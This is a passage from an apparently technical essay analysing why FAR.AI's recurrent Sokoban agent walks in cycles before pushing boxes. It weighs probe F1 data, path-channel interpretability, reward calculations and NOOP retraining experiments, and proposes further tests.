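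The F1 score measures how well the plan matches what the agent later does, not whether the plan is good. If the agent exactly follows a plan that makes the level unsolvable, the score is still 100%.

### Cycles compared with ordinary play

Plans tend to get longer and more accurate as a game goes on, so comparing a cycle at step 3 with ordinary play at step 20 would be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another, randomly chosen game in which the agent was not circling.

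| | Cycle steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start, hard levels | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Rise in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Rise in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

The agent's plans are worse at the start of a cycle than in ordinary play, but they then improve about 60% faster. The differences are larger than the margins of error, which are 0.15 points for each improvement on the hard levels and at most 0.06 on the medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent uses cycles to refine its plan.

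The faster rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group matched the steps on time but not on plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve. On the hard levels, the average plan is 48.87 points short of a perfect score at the start of a cycle, compared with 31.87 points in ordinary play. Each step closes 2.0% of this gap during cycles and 1.9% during ordinary play. If plans generally improve in proportion to the gap, the difference in starting quality explains nearly all of the difference in speed.

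This calculation is rough, because nobody has shown that plans improve in proportion to the gap, and the probe can't be expected to reach 100% even for a finished plan. But a more realistic ceiling makes the result less favorable to pacing. If the best attainable score is 86.4%, the probe's overall F1, cycles close 2.7% of the gap per step and ordinary play closes 3.3%. The same check isn't possible for the medium levels, because the group doesn't give their starting scores. Comparing cycle steps with ordinary steps that match them in both time and F1 would settle the question.

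Pushes also distort the comparison, because the agent pushes boxes during ordinary play but not while pacing. Each push removes an arrow from the map because the box has left that square. Suppose the probe marks ten squares, eight of them correctly, and misses eight others, for an F1 of about 62%. If the agent then makes one of the eight predicted pushes, seven of the nine remaining marks are correct and the probe still misses eight. The F1 falls to about 58%, although the rest of the plan is unchanged. If every push lowered the score this much, a push on one ordinary step in nine would produce the whole 0.36-point difference on the hard levels.

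The plan's growth is less sensitive to this problem. Each push removes at most one square, so about two thirds of the ordinary steps would have to be pushes to explain the difference of 0.66 squares. That seems too many for the start of a game, when the player is often still walking to the first box. But a plan that starts short has more squares to add, so the lack of matching on quality affects this result too. The fairest comparison would be with ordinary steps on which the player only walks.

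### Whether cycles start from poor plans

The main evidence that the agent paces for time is that it circles when its plan is poor and the plan then improves. The plan doesn't have to improve faster during cycles. The network runs three ticks per step whether or not the player is circling, so we would expect similar plans to improve at similar rates. The 17-point difference in starting F1 is therefore more important than the rate of improvement.

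However, locked levels could account for some or all of it. Taufeeque and colleagues later dissected the network and reported that the agent solves only 42.8% of the hard levels. It often circles after locking a level. If no box moves again, every push the probe predicts is wrong and the F1 score is zero. If a quarter of the cycles on the hard levels were of this kind, and the rest started from plans as good as those in ordinary play, the average F1 score would be 51.1%, almost exactly the reported figure.

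The group doesn't mention excluding locked levels from this comparison. Cycles in locked levels would not explain the faster rise, since a score stuck at zero doesn't improve, but they could make the starting plans look worse than they are. Using only levels the agent later solves would remove the problem.

If the 17-point shortfall in starting F1 is real, a six-step cycle makes up only about 6 points of it, at 0.96 points per step. So when the agent stops circling, its plan is on average still much worse than usual for that time. This makes it less likely that the agent waits until it has found a complete solution. But it may only need a good plan for the first box before it starts pushing, and the average could hide a few sudden jumps among many steps without progress. Aligning the cycles by their last step and plotting F1 around that point would show whether the plan typically improves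 sharply just before the agent stops circling.

The improvements in the plan also vary a lot from step to step, and the ranges for cycles and ordinary play overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that cycles with no more improvement than usual could be accidental. But improvement isn't a reliable way to tell deliberate cycles from accidental ones, because an agent could circle to gain computation time and make no progress, and an accidental cycle still gives the network ticks in which the plan can improve.

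### Plans during thinking steps

Forced thinking steps avoid the problem with pushes, because the player stands still and each level's plan can be compared with its earlier state. Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with their own DRC(3,3) agent, trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as many as FAR.AI's agent. They held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 games and read out the plan after each of the 15 ticks.

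They scored the plans by macro F1, the average of separate F1 scores for the four directions and for "never". The score rose over the 15 ticks for both the boxes' routes and the player's route. FAR.AI's agent behaves the same way, and its plans also get longer during thinking steps.

Bush and colleagues checked that their probes were not computing the plan themselves. Probes given the agent's observation of the board (in their study a symbolic description, not an image) did much worse than probes given the network's memory. A probe that read the memory at a single square did almost as well as one that also read the neighboring squares, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

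In one of their examples, a hand-made level, the plan after three ticks sends two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes can't reach any other target. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the plan for the other box switches to a different target. The network chooses its first move after three ticks, when the plan is still faulty, but one extra step gives it enough ticks to correct the plan.

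This is better evidence than comparing cycles with ordinary play that time alone brings the plan closer to what the agent eventually does. It doesn't show when the agent takes that time on its own, because the experimenters imposed the thinking steps on every level. The network may also just be settling on one of several plans. If it has two equally good routes and gradually commits to one, the F1 score rises even though the plan is no better. It would help to run the decoded plan in a simulator after each tick and check how often it solves the level.

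### What the network does in each tick

In a paper published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the ticks change the plan. The probe combines information from many channels, but the group found that individual channels, which they call "path channels", hold the plan in a simpler form. For example, a strong activation at one square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for box moves changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the probe's best-case figure of 82.5%.

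The network builds a route from both ends. Filters that respond to the image place the first arrows next to the boxes and targets. "Plan-extension kernels", small grids of weights inside the recurrent layers, then extend the route one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target, until the two parts meet. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight.

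Walls produce negative activations in the path channels, which stop the route from growing. The kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, erasing the part that led to the wall. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

In one 20×20 test level, the part of the planned route that grows back from the target passes a junction, turns a corner and runs into a wall at step 5. Negative values then spread back to the junction and weaken the direction the route had taken, so the alternative direction replaces it. By step 9, according to the slides of a talk by Taufeeque and colleagues, the network has found the correct route. Replacing the wrong turn took about four steps, or twelve ticks. When the group forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall.

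They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation. Making the negative activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for nearer moves. The rate is lower for nearer moves perhaps because negative activations there also come from competition between directions.

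This mechanism gives a reason why pacing could help. Extending a route takes time, and correcting one takes longer, because the network has to send the signal that the route fails back to the junction before it can extend another. If the agent pushes a box before this has happened, it may act on a route that the network would have erased a few ticks later. Whether this process counts as search is disputed, but the benefit of extra ticks doesn't depend on the answer.

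The mechanism can also produce loops without waiting. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both are active after the first ticks, and the competition at the box's square isn't decided until the sixth tick, after the agent has made its first move. If that move suits the losing route, the agent has to turn back. This is a plausible explanation for the false start on the artificial level described earlier. Slow planning therefore makes extra time useful and also causes some of the detours that provide it.

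Walking may also change the plan in a way that standing still does not. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the player one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, even when the change makes no sense for solving the level. A pacing agent moves at every step, so the network sees a slightly different image each time and may drop a plan it would otherwise have kept. This could be one reason walking a cycle prevents further cycles more reliably than thinking steps do, but nobody has tested it.

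The dissection doesn't identify any part of the network that holds the player back until a route is complete, but it does show which channels to check. The network copies the planned box routes into separate channels for the player's movements, adds a path from the player to the box, and picks the next move from the result. If a cycle is a false start, these channels should contain a path towards a box when the cycle begins, and that path should then disappear. If the agent is deliberately passing time, they might contain the whole cycle in advance, or no clear path to any box. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report what these channels contain during cycles.

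### Whether the network registers that it is circling

Taufeeque and colleagues used a "pacing probe", which reads the memory of the whole grid at once, to detect cycles. It reached an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. They describe this as not much better and suggest that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle.

The result is weak but better than chance. By the earlier estimate, about 6.8% of the steps in the data belong to a cycle. With an F1 score of 31.0%, at least 18% of the steps the probe marks must be cycle steps, even if it misses none. That is nearly three times the rate for random marks. If its precision and recall are equal, both are 31%, and it misses more than two thirds of the cycle steps.

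Some of this success probably comes from facts that correlate with cycling. The agent cycles in locked levels, so a probe that detects hopeless positions would find some cycles. Information about time could also help, because cycles are more common at some points in the game than at others. In the dissection, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel whose activation on the walls rises steadily over the game. A useful baseline would be a probe given only the step number and whether the level is locked. If it also reached about 31%, the original probe's success would not be evidence that the network represents cycling itself.

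A low score doesn't show that the information is missing either. The probe is linear, so it would miss anything the network encodes in a more complicated way. Its data also leave out the first five steps of each game, so a larger share of the loops probably come from locked levels, where looping has little to do with planning.

The label is also hard to predict, because a step counts as part of a cycle only if the player later returns to an earlier position. On the first step of a loop, that depends entirely on future moves, so if the agent decides one move at a time, even an ideal reading of its memory couldn't reveal whether the player will come back.

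More importantly, the agent could pace to gain computation time without representing that it is in a cycle. The network would only need to keep the player moving and avoid pushing boxes until the plan is complete. That would require some signal of how complete the plan is, which a probe for cycles might not find. The weak result is therefore evidence against a distinct "pacing mode", but it provides little evidence about whether pacing depends on the state of the plan.

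A direct test would be to write a complete, correct plan into the path channels just before a cycle would begin, without running any extra ticks. If the agent circles because its plan is incomplete, it should start solving the level at once. Erasing a good plan should make it circle on levels where it normally wouldn't. The group's edits on the artificial level with two routes come close to the first test, since the player stopped turning back once they had fixed its route. But that level has only one box, and they haven't reported the same experiment on the ordinary levels where they counted cycles.

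## When pacing arises in training and whether the reward pays for it

During training, FAR.AI saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, which show when extra thinking time began to help the agent. They could also show when it began to pace, but nobody has published that measurement. We can still use the reward figures to calculate how much reward the agent loses by making a loop, and on what kinds of levels it would gain more than it loses.

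### When extra time began to help

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the first version of FAR.AI's paper, tracked the planning effect across training. At each checkpoint, they compared the share of levels solved after eight thinking steps with the share solved after none. A strong effect appeared within the first 70 million steps, or about 3.5% of the training. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held on the hard levels and slowly declined on the medium ones. (The first version describes the effect on hard levels as still growing, while a later one has it level off. In both, it does not shrink.)

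The agent's success without thinking steps kept rising over the same period:

| Training steps | Unfiltered test levels solved | Medium validation levels solved | Average return on medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | −0.98 |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 2.62 |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 3.40 |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 4.52 |

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues studied the early period more closely by saving a checkpoint of a separately trained DRC(3,3) every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, because a probe that predicts an agent's future moves goes out of date when the agent changes. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each checkpoint failed without thinking steps but solved when given five. The checkpoints that gained most from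 the extra steps also had the plans that the probes could read best and that improved most during those steps.

Many things improve together early in training, which weakens this correlation as evidence. The count also leaves out levels lost. For FAR.AI's finished agent, counting only the gains from six thinking steps would overstate the benefit by almost half. Still, both agents learned early to use extra time.

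These results show when in training the agent starts to benefit from extra time, but not when it starts to pace. The planning effect measures how the agent uses time that the experimenters impose. An agent could benefit from imposed time for a billion training steps before it took any extra time on its own.

### Why the effect declines on medium levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest two reasons why imposed thinking steps help less later in training. The network's heuristics may improve, so that it needs extra computation on fewer levels, and it may also get better at pacing when it needs that computation.

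The first half of this conjecture could be enough by itself. Thinking steps can only raise the solve rate on levels the agent would otherwise fail, and the share of medium levels it fails fell from 52.1% at 100 million steps to 23.4% at the end of training. The final gain of 4.7 points is 20% of the remaining failures. The same proportion at 100 million steps would have been 10.5 points. Unless the early gain was larger than that, thinking steps became more effective on the levels the agent would otherwise fail, even as the total gain shrank.

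The hard levels are a problem for the second half. If the agent had learned to pace whenever it needed time, imposed thinking steps should have become less useful on those levels too, and they didn't. The agent may have learned to pace well only on the kinds of level it met often in training, and the unfiltered set contains few puzzles that hard. But the simpler explanation also fits, because the finished agent fails more than half of the hard levels, so thinking steps could still help on many of them.

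The decline also comes from a single training run, the one the group chose for its main results. The group's five runs of this design fluctuated widely over time, so it would be worth checking whether the planning effect declines in the other four.

### What would date the pacing

To date the pacing, FAR.AI would have to count cycles at each checkpoint. Its published count covers only the finished agent.

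Counting cycles would be a misleading way to measure pacing early in training, because an untrained agent loops often. In an open room, a player moving at random reverses its previous move a quarter of the time, so it has a 68% chance of doing so at least once in its first five moves. The fully trained agent made a cycle in at most 28% of its medium games, if the published count covers one game per level. So training removed most of the agent's loops, and the total number of cycles probably fell steeply before any deliberate pacing could have appeared.

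A more useful count would include only cycles the agent completes before its first push, on the same medium levels each time. Checkpoints every 5 million steps up to 100 million, then at 200 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion, would cover the planning effect's rise and decline. The experimenters should run each checkpoint twice, once sampling moves from the network's probabilities, as in training, and once always taking the most probable move. Loops that disappear in the second run come from random choice.

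They should then separate the levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps from those it solves without them. If the agent paces to gain time, its loops should at some point in training become more common on the first group than on the second. That point would be a reasonable estimate of when pacing starts. If the conjecture about knowing when to pace is right, the difference should then widen while the planning effect on medium levels declines.

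For now, the planning effect gives only the earliest time at which training could have rewarded loops for the computation they provide. That is when the computation first became useful, which for this agent was some time in the first 70 million steps.

### What a loop costs

How much pacing has to improve the agent's chance of success depends on what success and failure are worth, so this example uses the following assumptions:

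- Without pacing, the agent solves the level in 30 steps, the median on the unfiltered training levels, or fails.
- When it succeeds, it places the boxes at steps 8, 15, 23 and 30.
- When it fails, it places the first three boxes at the same times, never places the fourth, and plays on until step 120.
- Pacing comes before everything else, delays each box by its own length, and changes nothing except the chance of success.

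Without discounting, a success is worth 11 points. A failure earns 3 points for the boxes and loses 12 in step penalties, for a total of −9. Success is therefore worth 20 points more than failure. Six steps of pacing reduce the return from a success by 0.6 and don't change the return from a failure, because a failed game lasts 120 steps anyway. If *p* is the chance of success without pacing and *q* the chance with it, pacing pays when

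19.4*q* > 20*p*

An agent with a 75% chance of success would need to raise it to 77.3%. The required increase never exceeds 3 points.

Training maximises the discounted return, however. At the rate of 0.97, the distant bonus for finishing loses much of its value, and so do most of the penalties for a failed game. A success is now worth 4.52 points and a failure −1.27, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 5.80. After six steps of pacing, a success is worth 3.21 and a failure −1.60. Pacing pays when

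3.21*q* − 1.60(1 − *q*) > 4.52*p* − 1.27(1 − *p*)

or roughly when *q* > 1.20*p* + 0.07. The same calculation for a two-step cycle gives *q* > 1.06*p* + 0.02. In percentage points, the agent's chance of success has to rise by at least this much:

| Chance of success without pacing | Two steps, no discount | Two steps, discounted | Six steps, no discount | Six steps, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
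| 25% | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 22.2 |
| 95% | 1.0 | cannot pay | 2.9 | cannot pay |

With discounting, six steps of pacing can't increase the agent's expected return on a level it already has more than a 77% chance of solving, even if they make success certain. For a two-step cycle, the threshold is 92%.

The agent's reported returns suggest that 30 steps is a reasonable assumption for the training levels. If failures score −9, an average return of 10.52 on unfiltered levels implies that a solved level takes about 33 steps. The same calculation gives about 54 steps for the medium levels. Pacing is harder to justify in solutions of that length because the bonus for finishing is even further away. At a 50% chance of success, six steps of pacing would have to raise that chance by about 21 percentage points to be worthwhile, up from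 17.

### Why pacing can pay on some levels but not on all

Six steps of pacing raise the discounted return by about 4.5 points on a level that the agent solves only if it paces, and lower it by about 1.3 points on a level that the agent would have solved anyway. The gains therefore offset the losses if a little under one in four of the levels on which the agent paces are ones it would otherwise fail, assuming it would have solved the rest without pacing. For a two-step cycle, the required share is only one in twelve or thirteen.

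Pacing for six steps on every level would fall far short of breaking even. On the medium set, six imposed thinking steps produce a net gain of 4.7 levels in a hundred. To break even, the agent would have to choose levels where rescues are about five times as common. Without discounting, pacing on every medium level might be worthwhile, since the required gain would be only 2.4 levels in a hundred, but the agent was not trained on that objective.

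The agent was trained only on unfiltered levels, where it has even less to gain from pacing. By the end of training it fails 0.7% of them. Solving these would add about 0.14 points to the average undiscounted return, less than the 0.2-point penalty for a single two-step cycle. Extra time can also shorten solutions, as it did on 19% of the medium levels. But to make six steps of pacing worthwhile on every unfiltered level, the extra time would have to save nearly five steps per level on average.

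This is why Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent's haste could be optimal for a "bounded rational agent", one that makes the best use of limited computation. An agent that starts pushing boxes early makes some levels unsolvable that it could have solved, but it finishes most levels sooner and can get more reward on average. Its failures on medium levels are therefore not by themselves evidence that training produced a poor policy.

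However, the argument doesn't justify every hasty mistake, because the agent could still do better by pacing more selectively. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't solve the level. Their agent solved none of these levels by default but most of them after a few thinking steps. Under the assumptions above, an agent with no chance of success needs to raise that chance by only 2 percentage points to justify a two-step cycle, or by 7 to justify six steps. Pacing would easily have been worth the extra steps on these levels, but the agent didn't pace enough to benefit.

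These were hand-made levels, and the agent had much less training than FAR.AI's. But the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded on similar levels suggest a reason for the mistake. After three ticks, the network already planned to step towards the first box and push it. The planned route extended backwards from the far end of the corridor only later, showing that the entrance had to stay open. If the agent tends to pace when its plan is visibly incomplete, it will not pace in cases like this, where the plan for its next move looks settled but is wrong.

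A simple experiment could test whether the finished agent's loops increase its discounted return. Before its first push, the player never needs to revisit a square, except to leave a dead end. The experimenters could forbid unnecessary revisits, make the agent take its next most probable move instead, and compare its return with the undisturbed agent's on the levels where it normally loops. A higher return for the undisturbed agent would mean that pacing helps. If its return is lower, the agent either paces on the wrong levels or paces for a reason unrelated to the reward.

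The published success rates are only weak evidence about whether pacing helps the agent solve levels. The ResNet has no memory, so it can't use pacing to gain computation time. If pacing lets DRC(3,3) solve many difficult levels it would otherwise fail, DRC(3,3) should do better on medium levels than a ResNet that solves the same share of unfiltered ones. Two pairs of checkpoints allow this comparison. At 95.4% on unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of the medium levels and DRC(3,3) 47.9%. At 97.9%, the ResNet solved 59.4% and DRC(3,3) 66.6%. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted many more checkpoints and concluded that both networks follow the same curve. An advantage from pacing could still be too small to see in this comparison, since the unfiltered test set has only 1,000 levels and the two networks differ in many other ways.

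### How training could have built the habit

The training algorithm needs no notion of planning time to produce pacing. One hypothesis is that the habit grew out of the random back-and-forth moves of early training:

1. At first, the agent moves almost at random and often undoes its own steps. Its memory holds no useful plan, so these reversals only cost it reward, and training makes them rarer.
2. The network learns to extend planned routes from tick to tick. From then on, a reversal before the first push gives it time to complete or correct a route.
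3. On levels where the plan was incomplete, games with an accidental reversal now turn out slightly better than the network expected. Training makes the same moves more likely when the memory is in a similar state. On levels where the plan was already good, reversals still cost reward, and training continues to suppress them.
4. Because the network chooses its moves from its memory, it can learn to tell these situations apart, and it keeps the loops mainly where they help.

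No one has observed this sequence in the checkpoints, but some theory supports the third step. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, add "thought actions" to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A thought action earns no reward and doesn't change the world, but it changes the agent's internal state and therefore what the agent does next. They prove that an update will select a thought action only if the agent expects the new internal state to bring enough extra reward to make up for the delay. The agent must therefore be able to act better after thinking before training can reinforce thinking, just as the second step in the hypothesis above has to come before the third.

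They also prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, since it could immediately take the action it would have taken after thinking. In their example, an agent walks along a row of ten squares towards a goal. One of its two internal states starts with a bad policy and the other with a good one. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the good state and then walks. After four rounds, it switches only when far from the goal, and after ten it walks directly from either state.

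The decline of the planning effect on medium levels looks similar, but the proof doesn't imply that a Sokoban agent should stop pacing. The proof assumes that the agent can learn the right action for each situation directly, whereas DRC(3,3) has only three ticks to find its first move. On a level that needs a longer calculation, the best policy this network can carry out may still include a loop. Hanna and Corrado also assume that rewards are never negative, while every loop in Sokoban adds step penalties, so the gain from thinking has to be larger than in their model.

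The link between a loop and its benefit is the least certain part of the hypothesis. FAR.AI's algorithm learns from segments of 20 steps, so the bonus for a level solved 30 steps after a loop usually isn't in the same segment as the loop. Within a segment, the setting λ, which the group fixed at 0.5, roughly halves the influence of later surprises with each step. Together with the discount, this leaves a surprise six steps later with about 1% of its full weight.

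Most of the credit for a loop therefore has to come from the network's value estimate. If the estimated discounted return is 4 points before a step of pacing, it has to be at least 4.23 afterwards to make up for the step penalty and discounting, because (4 + 0.1) / 0.97 = 4.23. Later steps can make up for a shortfall, but only the next few count for much. So training is likely to reinforce pacing only if the value estimate rises quickly when the network's plan improves.

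Cycles may not always raise the value estimate. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could predict the estimate almost perfectly from the network's average activations, and suggest that it mostly reflects how many squares the player will step on. If so, a half-finished route could make a level look shorter than it is. Completing the route during a loop would then lower the value estimate, and training would discourage the loop. Recording the value estimate during the trained agent's cycles would show whether it rises or falls.

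Designers can also give an agent direct control over its thinking time. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), an agent refines its internal representation for a variable number of steps before it acts. Training treats the stopping point and the action as one decision, so the agent learns both from the return that follows. DRC(3,3) has no such control, so training can lengthen its thinking only by changing how it moves.

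Loops could also survive without reinforcement, as noise that training never removed. Training would suppress them when the agent has a usable plan and leave them when it doesn't have one yet. The trained agent would then loop mostly at the start of a level and when its plan is poor, just as it would if training had reinforced looping.

Experimenters could use the checkpoints to tell these two histories apart. At each checkpoint, they would select moments before the first push when the probes show an incomplete plan, and measure how often the agent reverses its last move. If loops are only a remnant of early training, that rate should start near the 25% expected from random moves and stay there or fall. If it falls at first and rises again after thinking time becomes useful, or climbs well above 25%, training has probably reinforced pacing.

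## Agents trained or built differently

The cycle counts so far come almost entirely from one trained network. If that network paces to gain computation, then networks penalized differently for waiting, or given more or less computation per step, should pace differently. Taufeeque and colleagues trained several such networks, and other groups have since built agents that can compute for longer without moving the player.

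### Retraining with an action that does nothing

The original agent could not stand still, except perhaps by walking into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of DRC(3,3) with a fifth action, a NOOP, during which the network runs its usual three ticks. A move still carried a penalty of 0.1 points, while the penalty for a NOOP was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks at each NOOP penalty, for 800 million steps each.

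They expected an agent that stalls on purpose to stall in the way that incurs the smallest penalty, so NOOPs should replace circling moves as the penalty for a NOOP falls. They also expected the total number of steps in cycles, counting NOOPs, to stay the same, because every step is still penalized and the agent should finish the level as quickly as it can.

The results roughly matched both predictions. The agents used the NOOP more often when its penalty was smaller, while the total number of cycle steps per game decreased only slightly. The group left out cycles after the last box placement in a game, so circling in locked levels should have had less influence here than on the earlier count of 13,702. They conclude that most cycles are deliberate and that a small fraction may be accidental.

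Strictly, an agent that weighs the benefits of waiting against the reward it loses should wait a little longer when it loses less. But halving the penalty reduced that loss by less than half, because an idle step also delays every later reward. With a discounted return of 4.5 points still to come, the agent loses about 0.24 points per idle step at the full penalty and 0.19 at half of it, a drop of about a fifth. A constant total is therefore not a serious problem for the group's interpretation.

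The more important weakness is that an agent that stalls for any reason would choose the way that loses fewer points. That choice saves up to 0.05 points on the same step, and the training algorithm learns from immediate rewards much more easily than from the reward for solving a level 30 steps later.

False starts could even explain both results. Suppose two routes look equally good, and one more step of computation will show which is right. The agent can guess or stand still:

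- If it guesses, it is right half the time and loses nothing. Otherwise it has to walk back, which wastes two steps. On average, guessing wastes one step.
- If it stands still, it always wastes one step.

Guessing and standing still waste the same number of steps on average, but they lose different numbers of points. In the earlier example of a 30-step solution, worth 4.52 points, guessing loses 0.232 points on average. A NOOP loses 0.236 points at the full penalty, 0.226 at a penalty of 0.09 and 0.186 at 0.05. Standing still is therefore better once the penalty for a NOOP is slightly lower than for a move. So even if all the original agent's circles were wrong guesses, an agent retrained with a lower NOOP penalty should learn to stand still, and the total number of wasted steps would stay constant. The retrained agent would then be waiting on purpose, although the original had not been.

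The experiment is better evidence against the idea that the pacing is noise. If the agents reversed direction at random, regardless of their plans, lightly penalized NOOPs would probably have added idle steps without removing many of the reversals, and the total would have risen.

Another useful experiment would be to train an agent with a NOOP that freezes the network's memory. This action would carry the same penalty as an ordinary NOOP but provide no computation. An agent that stalls to compute should ignore it and go back to pacing, whereas one that stalls for another reason should use it as often as it used the ordinary NOOP.

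The retrained agents' success rates are harder to explain. They ranged from 60% to 70% on medium validation levels, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as similar performance. But that difference is more than twice the gain from giving the original agent six thinking steps. Judging by the original agent's progress, we would expect about 70% after 800 million steps of training, and 60% is well below that.

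If a NOOP gives the network as much useful computation as a circling step, and the agents take about as many idle steps in total, the success rate should not fall. Part of the decline could be chance, because FAR.AI's training runs vary a lot. The smaller NOOP penalty also reduces the total penalty for failure, since the agent can stand still until the time limit at half the usual penalty per step. In the same example, a failed game scores −0.49 points instead of −1.27 if the agent waits out the rest of the game after placing its third box. The gap between success and failure then shrinks from 5.80 points to 5.01, which slightly weakens the training incentive to prevent locked levels.

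### A smaller network that also paces

DRC(1,1) makes one layer pass before each move, while DRC(3,3) makes nine. It has 987,525 parameters, about three quarters as many as DRC(3,3), and solves fewer levels. Its plans are also less complete. A probe for the boxes' future directions reached an F1 score of 72.3%, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3), and the probe was especially weak on moves far in the future.

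DRC(1,1) also makes cycles at the start of levels, and thinking steps remove about 60% of them, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that more of DRC(1,1)'s cycles are accidental. But each thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only a ninth as many layer passes, so the same number of steps should remove fewer of its cycles even if both networks circled only to gain computation.

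A stronger test would compare how much the two networks pace on levels that both solve. If pacing makes up for missing computation, DRC(1,1) should pace more often or for longer. But it might not match DRC(3,3)'s total computation, because its planning seems more limited. With more thinking steps, DRC(3,3) tends to solve levels with longer optimal solutions, but DRC(1,1) does not.

FAR.AI reproduced the smaller network least well, and the network's learning curve did not match DeepMind's. Pacing therefore occurs in more than one network, but the second example comes from an agent that may not have learned as much as its design allows.

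### Whether more training would remove the cycles

The memoryless ResNet got the same amount of training as the recurrent agent and almost never makes cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that pacing could be a wasteful habit, of the kind reinforcement learning often leaves in an agent, that more training would remove. They conclude that this amount of training is enough to remove cycles that do a lot of harm, and probably also those that do moderate harm.

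The ResNet seems to plan. A probe trained on its activations predicts the boxes' future directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the score for DRC(3,3). But the ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every step, layer by layer, and the plan doesn't improve as the game goes on. If the game returns to an earlier state, a ResNet that always takes the most probable move will therefore repeat the cycle until the time limit.

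A cycle therefore lowers the ResNet's score much more than DRC(3,3)'s. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a ResNet that gets trapped before its first push earns −3.25 points instead of 4.52, a loss of almost 8 points. A two-step cycle lowers DRC(3,3)'s score by less than half a point, even if the extra computation is useless. During training, the ResNet chooses its moves partly at random and can escape, so it loses fewer points. The comparison shows that training can remove cycles that lose many points, but it is weak evidence that training would remove cycles as harmless as DRC(3,3)'s.

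A better comparison would be an agent that can leave a cycle but gains no planning time from cycling. For example, FAR.AI could train a memoryless network that receives both the step number and the image. Its input would change when the player returned to a square, so it would not have to repeat the same move, but it would still compute every plan from scratch. If it made as many early cycles as DRC(3,3), pacing could well be a leftover behavior that training gave little incentive to remove. If it made almost none, extra computation would be a much more likely explanation for the cycles that remain in DRC(3,3).

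### Planning during ordinary walks

An agent with memory can also plan while it makes moves that it needs anyway. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network can rely on this. They trained ConvLSTM agents on Sokoban for 50 million steps. The agents ran through their layers only once per step, and their memory was either kept from step to step or wiped each time. They varied the number of layers while keeping the total computation per step about the same, so networks with fewer layers did more work in parallel within each layer.

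At the largest of three computation budgets, the agents solved the following shares of the unfiltered test levels:

| Layers per step | Memory carried over | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A network without memory needs many layers because it has to work out each move within a single step, but even one layer is almost enough for a network with memory. Anokhin and colleagues then trained probes to read the player's future route from the networks' activations. The four-layer network's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer network's plan caught up over the next few steps.

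The two-layer network therefore got some of its planning time from steps in the game, as it must if pacing gives agents time to compute, but those steps could all have been moves it needed anyway.

Anokhin and colleagues don't report how often their agents paced. They used InstaDeep's version of Sokoban, where each step also subtracts 0.1 points, and say their two-layer and four-layer networks performed almost identically. So the two-layer network probably didn't pace much more than the four-layer one. A small difference in pacing could still have gone unnoticed, since one extra two-step cycle in every ten levels would lower the average return by only 0.02 points.

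This suggests a test on FAR.AI's original agent. If the agent circles because its plan isn't ready, it should circle more often when the first box is close, since a longer walk would let it plan on the way. Random reversals would produce the opposite pattern, because a longer walk gives the agent more chances to turn around. The test would need levels of similar difficulty but no new training.

### Agents that compute for longer within a step

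Some agents repeat part of their computation before each action without using a step in the game. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues applied the same small recurrent block several times per decision, which increased computation without adding parameters. In their hardest box-moving tasks, increasing the repetitions from one to ten raised performance by up to a factor of ten.

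They also measured when in a game the computation was most useful. They took an agent that used five repetitions per decision and calculated how much expected return it would lose if an agent with only one repetition took over for the next *n* steps:

value of compute = *v*₅(*s*₀) − (discounted reward over *n* steps with one repetition + γⁿ × *v*₅(*s*ₙ))

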